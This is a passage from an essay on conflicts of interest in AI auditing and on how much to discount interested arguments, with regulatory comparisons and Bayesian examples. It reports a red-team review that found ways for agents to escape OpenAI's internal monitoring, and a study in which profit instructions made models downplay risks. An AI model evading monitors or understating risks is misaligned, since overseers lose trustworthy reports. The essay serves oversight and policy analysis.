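In most outside testing of AI models, the company decides who gets access, as in the old system in Gujarat. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York's law creates a state office to oversee the largest developers but doesn't assign them auditors either. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever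 is higher. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, so the regulator can choose the evaluator, as in the Gujarat experiment.

A recent example of a voluntary review is *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which the evaluation group METR published in October 2026. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

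The review exposed embarrassing gaps and OpenAI acted on them, which is what an audit should achieve. But the review required OpenAI's consent. A company that expected worse results could decline, just as a drug company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and the public would see only the reviews that companies agreed to.

Banning fees that depend on the result, as in Anthropic's October draft bill, isn't enough to keep auditors independent. Gujarat's factories didn't need to pay extra for a clean report, because they could hire a different auditor next time. A regulator could instead pay evaluators at a fixed rate from a central pool funded by a levy on AI companies.

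Random assignment would be difficult because few organizations can test the most advanced models, and some of them share funders or have close ties to the companies. A regulator could still draw from a short list and exclude anyone with a recent connection. Random assignment would also protect companies from evaluators biased against them. A safety group that depends on public concern about AI has a reason to find danger, but it couldn't choose the company it most wanted to criticize.

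An evaluator also needs enough access. Gujarat's auditors could measure a plant's emissions at the chimney, but an AI evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model can't see how the company trained it or what the company does with stronger models it hasn't released. The access Amodei has promised, similar to an employee's, would solve much of this problem if every company had to offer it.

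Back-checks would transfer well to some parts of an AI audit. If an evaluator reports that a model completed a dangerous task in 12% of attempts, a second team can repeat the test on the same version. The second team can't check a judgment that the overall risk is acceptable by repeating a test, but it could make its own judgment without seeing the first.

Such checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat because there are few frontier models to audit each year. If each false report has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 11% chance of escaping all checks, but one who files two has a 64% chance. A regulator would therefore need to recheck perhaps half the results, or all of them.

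Barrios and colleagues found that trust in a finding fell by 52% when a company that supplied data could review the results, but rose by 12% when it had given up that right. AI companies have a fair reason to want some control over what auditors publish, since a detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system could help someone do it. Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter* describes a compromise for academic journals that would also suit AI audits. Journals would reject any paper that the data's owner had a right to review for anything beyond confidentiality. Under the same rule, an AI company could remove the instructions for an attack from an audit report, but not the finding that the attack worked.

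### Language models as auditors

AI companies already use language models to monitor other models, and a shortage of human evaluators will make it tempting to use them for audits too. A model has no financial stake in an audit, but the people who write its instructions might. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how much those instructions matter.

In the main experiment, eight models from different developers acted as a financial assistant at an imaginary maker of cleaning products. In each of 3,600 trials, a model read one document containing an ambiguous warning sign. For example, one document showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, with a reassuring comment from the company's safety coordinator. Some models received only a description of the job and the company's policies. Others were also told that their main objective was to maximize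 profitability, and reminded to report material risks and not to escalate routine matters.

The profit instruction made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassurance and dismiss the risk. With the instruction, they recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, compared with 74.4% without it. They also rated the same problems as less severe. The models mentioned the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of cases with or without the instruction, but with it they more often cited profit as a reason to dismiss the risk.

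Removing the warning against needless escalation didn't remove the effect, and even an instruction to use "sound business judgment" had a similar effect. An equally forceful instruction to put safety first changed almost nothing. This may mean that the models were not simply following instructions, or that they were already about as cautious as the safety instruction required.

According to So, this is motivated reasoning, similar to what Kunda describes in people. The outputs look alike, but a model that has learned from human writing may be imitating how people in business justify such decisions, without wanting anything. An auditor who has to rely on the severity rating has the same problem in both cases.

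The effect exceeded 15 percentage points in OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but was close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. None of the eight models tested is among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models may do better, since in a small follow-up the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it was allowed to reason at greater length. The effect also depended on how ambiguous the danger was, and every model reported obvious dangers whatever its instructions.

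If a company audits itself with a language model, an outsider therefore needs to see the instructions as well as the report. It would be better if the regulator wrote the instructions and chose the model. Back-checks would be far cheaper than in Gujarat, because a second team can give the same documents to several models, with and without any mention of the company's goals, and compare the ratings. Repeating the whole main experiment would cost about $123, according to So's estimate. The experiment did not test whether a model rates the company that trained it more leniently, a question that matters more for audits of AI companies.

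## How far to discount an interested argument

Few claims about AI come with an audit, so a lawmaker who reads an executive's essay, or a campaigner's reply to it, usually has to decide how much to believe knowing only that the writer has a stake in the issue.

It is easiest to judge how far to discount an argument when the speaker's interests favor one answer and someone can check the claim. Gujarat's auditors gained by passing dirty factories, and a second measurement a couple of weeks later showed how often they did it. A chipmaker's chief executive also has an interest in saying that AI won't destroy humanity, but nobody can check that for years, so a reader can only trust him less and examine his reasons more closely. A company deciding whether its models matter morally has interests on both sides, so knowing about them doesn't tell a reader which way to correct. A critic who assumes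 that the company is biased towards whichever answer it gave is only disagreeing with that answer.

### Testimony and argument

To believe a claim because of who made it is to rely on testimony. An argument gives reasons that listeners can examine for themselves. As the philosopher Aikin explains in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (2025), we accept testimony from people we consider competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest casts doubt on their fairness, so we should look for other sources before believing them, but it doesn't make what they say false. The conflict matters much less once they have given their reasons, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it.

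The gap in Guillaume Verdon's argument from physics for accelerating AI would be just as visible if his company didn't sell computers. But when Dario Amodei warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, most readers could do little except decide how far to trust his judgment.

Many arguments about AI contain some testimony. Suppose a company argues that its monitoring catches nearly all dangerous behavior, that a model monitored this well is safe to release, and that its model is therefore safe to release. Outsiders can see that the conclusion follows and can dispute how much monitoring is enough, but only insiders know how much the monitoring catches, so an outsider who accepts that premise is taking the company's word for it.

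Aikin describes other situations in which the speaker still matters. A new fact can undermine most everyday arguments. Young adults carrying book bags on a campus are probably students, but that is less likely if they are wearing visitor badges. A company that publishes only its most reassuring safety tests is similarly withholding facts that could weaken its argument. Long technical arguments can also hide gaps that few readers would find. A person who gains from a policy even if it fails may accept weaker evidence for it than the people it would hurt.

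### When the origin of a belief matters

Judging a belief merely by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere. The argument was bad because there would be overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful even if the Nazis had never existed.

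Boudry thinks a claim's origins are often informative when direct evidence is missing. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you will stop taking him seriously, although the CIA could still be listening. Origins can also be a reason for trust. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an online essay, points out that we can't work through all the possible chess games ourselves, so we trust a move suggested by the computer Deep Blue because we know what kind of program chose it.

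A builder's stake matters more when there is less independent evidence. If an AI company publishes a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program accepts it, the company's wish to impress investors is no reason to doubt the proof. No program can check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so it is fair to ask how the person who made it arrived at it.

A suspicious origin takes away a reason to believe a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines reading a book about events on a distant planet, then learning that the author made them up and knew nothing about any such planet. You should stop believing the book, though it could still be true by chance. An engineer at an AI company is better placed than this author because she works with the models, and what they do affects what she believes. Her shares in the company may affect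 it too, but unless they explain her belief completely, her opinion is still some evidence.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock argues that people who accuse an opponent of bias are usually just warning others to check the opponent's claims carefully. He gives the example of a Canadian government scientist who told an audience in 2005 that people "with much to lose" were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When someone at the talk asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist said that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later suggested to him that his remark about people with much to lose was a warning to look closely at their arguments, and he replied, "Exactly!" But his answer at the talk went well beyond a warning. People who accuse AI companies or their critics of self-interest can just as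 easily go from warning about bias to claiming that their opponents aren't interested in the truth.

### Working out the discount

An interested statement is evidence, and its likelihood ratio determines how far it should move a listener. The ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The listener multiplies their prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that the speaker's reliability and the message's strength combine into a single likelihood ratio.

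Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is safe, or odds of 1 to 1. A neutral expert has an 80% chance of calling the model safe if it is safe and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, so when this expert says "safe", the odds become 4 to 1 and the official should now think there is an 80% chance that the model is safe.

Now suppose the expert's pay depends on reassuring people. He calls the model safe with a probability of 0.95 if it is and 0.7 if it isn't. The ratio falls to about 1.36, and the official's belief rises only to 58%. She learns little from his reassurance because he would probably have given it even if the model were unsafe. But it is still slight evidence of safety, so she would be overcorrecting if she took it as a sign of danger.

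If the paid expert warns that the model is unsafe, she should give his warning more weight than the neutral expert's. He gives this warning with a probability of 0.3 if the model is unsafe and 0.05 if it is safe, so her belief that it is unsafe rises to 86%, compared with 80% after a warning from the neutral expert. The paid expert has made a statement against interest, which is a claim that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. Psychologists who study persuasion have found that audiences trust speakers more when the speakers argue against their own interests.

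But the expert may also benefit from giving warnings, perhaps because they make him famous or make his employer's product sound powerful. If this increases the chance that he warns about a safe model from 5% to 20%, his warning raises her estimate of the probability of danger to only 60%.

| Speaker and statement | Probability if the statement is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the statement afterwards |
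|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert says "safe" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Expert paid to reassure says "safe" | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.36 | 58% |
| Expert paid to reassure says "unsafe" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| Expert who also gains from warnings says "unsafe" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 60% |

People who argue about whether AI companies' warnings are honest or just advertising largely disagree about whether the probability that a company would warn when there is nothing to fear is 0.05 or 0.2. If the rewards also make the expert more likely to warn about an unsafe model, raising that probability from 0.3 to 0.45, the official's belief in danger reaches 69%.

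All these figures are invented. Nobody has a record, like the one from Gujarat's back-checks, of how often AI executives give reassurance when there is a real danger. The official's starting point is also a matter of judgment. If she had started out thinking danger was 10% likely, the warning that raised her estimate from 50% to 86% would have raised it only to 40%. The calculation is still useful because, to do it, she has to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing anyway.

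Extra voices add little evidence when they share the same interest. If ten experts paid to reassure all said "safe", and each made mistakes independently of the others, they would raise a reader's confidence in that claim from 50% to 95%. But if they all own shares in the same company and would all have said "safe" for that reason, they count as about as much evidence as one expert, and the reader's confidence should stay near 58%. The same is true of ten campaigners who depend on one donor. A long list of signatures is most persuasive when the signers have different stakes.

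Hahn and colleagues point out that an only partly reliable source can change a belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company reports its safety tests honestly and a 40% chance that it would report perfect results whatever happened. Even if the tests are never wrong, a perfect report can raise belief in safety only from 50% to 71%. An independent audit can raise it further, but more test reports from the company can't.

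People seem to combine source and evidence in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 school students short conversations in which one person tried to convince another of a claim, for instance that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Better sources and stronger evidence each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the theory predicts. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports three experiments in which people judging arguments that linked an idea to Hitler were also sensitive to the probabilities that should matter. No participants in these studies were judging a speaker with money at stake, and most probably didn't care much about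 the answer.

### A motive for everyone

The main objection to discounting interested arguments is that anyone can find a motive for either side of any dispute, so someone who dislikes an argument can pick whichever motive would explain it away. A safety organization has a reason to exaggerate, because it raises money from people who think the danger is great, and a reason to sound moderate, because governments might then take it more seriously. A critic who dismisses warnings of extinction as hype may win followers who are tired of them, but may lose the attention that people who predict catastrophe receive. A journalist can attract readers by reporting that a chief executive wants to hand humanity over to machines, but may need that executive's cooperation for the next story. The journalist's employer may also be suing AI companies or selling them its archive.

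A motive chosen in that way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for the similar mistake of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he became so foolish. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes the reasoning: I am right, so my opponent is wrong; he is intelligent and well informed, so he must be biased. Anyone could use this to dismiss anyone else, including people who know far more. Jensen Huang's remark about "ulterior reasons" would be an example if his only evidence for them was his belief that the AI leaders who warn of doom were wrong.

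Discounting an argument because of the arguer's interests comes naturally. In an experiment Ballantyne describes, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought it was more self-interested than students who agreed did. People judge others' bias by their behavior but look for their own by examining their thoughts, which usually doesn't reveal it. Aikin expects people to see their own side's personal attacks as relevant and the other side's as fallacies. Such attacks may also do harm. In a study he cites, hostile comments on a balanced article about nanotechnology made readers who already had an opinion more extreme in it.

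The best answer to the objection is for the critic to make her predictions before reading what a person has said. She writes down what the person stands to gain, which claim that favors, and what statement would count against the theory that self-interest shaped the argument. She might predict that someone who owns shares in a chipmaker will oppose limits on computing power, or that someone who runs a group that evaluates AI models will support laws that require evaluation. She might also expect a journalist whose pay depends on traffic to write headlines more alarming than the articles beneath them. If a stake could push someone either way and the critic can't tell which push is stronger, she should make no prediction and apply no discount.

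Predictions of what people believe based on their self-interest can be wrong. For example, Dreksler and colleagues found in their survey that AI researchers don't simply believe whatever spares them duties.

It is hard to test fairly whether people's interests predict their opinions when those opinions are already well known. A critic could instead predict what they will say next, or ask someone who doesn't follow the debate to predict their opinions. For example, a researcher could give such a colleague a list of 40 people's jobs, shareholdings and funders, without their names. The colleague would predict whether each person supports a particular rule, and a third person would classify what each of them had said. If opinion were evenly divided, the colleague would get about 20 right by guessing, and would have less than a 1% chance of getting 28 or more. A high score would show that stakes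 and opinions are correlated, but not that one caused the other.

Ballantyne adds further conditions for discounting an opponent's opinion as biased. You need good reason to think that the stake biases judgments on this question and that it biases this person. You should also have looked for anything that counteracts the bias and found nothing. A father who says his son played best at a music contest is probably biased, but you should be less sure if he judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favor his own students. An AI company's safety researcher may likewise have a professional reputation that would suffer if she missed a danger. Ballantyne also warns that the strategy will "explode in our hands" if the accuser has the same kind of stake as the accused, because it discredits both.

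Both sides have stakes, but not necessarily equal ones. An AI founder usually has far more money at stake than a campaigner. But a campaigner whose whole identity depends on AI being dangerous might find it harder to change her mind than an engineer who could easily get another job.

### A procedure for readers and officials

Suppose an AI executive tells an official that his company mustn't pause, because careless rivals would then set the pace. The official could take five steps, some with better experimental support than others.

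1. Restate the argument without its author. A company should keep building powerful AI if others will build it anyway, if it is more careful than they are, and if its presence doesn't speed them up much. The support for this step is indirect. Hahn and colleagues showed that the same evidence is less convincing from a worse source, but they didn't test whether hiding the source leads to better judgments.

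2. Find the premise that the stake could bend. It will usually be vague or hard to check, like the claim that the company doesn't speed up its rivals much. There is reasonable experimental support for looking there, since people who took sides in the accident case disagreed more about what was fair than about what a judge would decide.

3. Ask who accepts that premise without having the stake. This step has the best support when there is something to measure, because the randomized trial in Gujarat found that independent auditors reported far more truthfully. The support is weaker for matters of opinion. Academics who study competition could tell the official whether new entrants usually speed up a race, but they would be judging from other industries.

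4. Check what the speaker said before acquiring the stake. The accident experiment supports this, because people who read the file before learning their roles were less biased. It lasted less than a day, though, and an executive may have changed his mind over several years for good reasons. If he used to say that one company could afford to pause, the official should ask what he has learned since.

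5. Ask what would change the speaker's mind. A good answer names something that could happen soon, such as a leading rival agreeing to the same pause. This step has the least support. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case had mixed results in the accident experiments, and Ballantyne passes on a warning from psychologists that the harder people try to consider the opposite view, the more they may convince themselves that they were right all along.

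No one appears to have tested the five steps together. If an important premise still rests on the executive's word after all five, the official should discount only that premise. She should do the same with a campaigner who says that no company can build powerful AI safely.

The official also has to consider her own stake, perhaps in a career built on promoting the AI industry or on regulating it. Ballantyne compares people in this position to a pilot at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can ruin her judgment while she feels clear-headed. The pilot needs an oxygen detector because she can't rely on how she feels. Before the executive arrives, the official could write down what would change her mind and show it to a colleague who disagrees with her.
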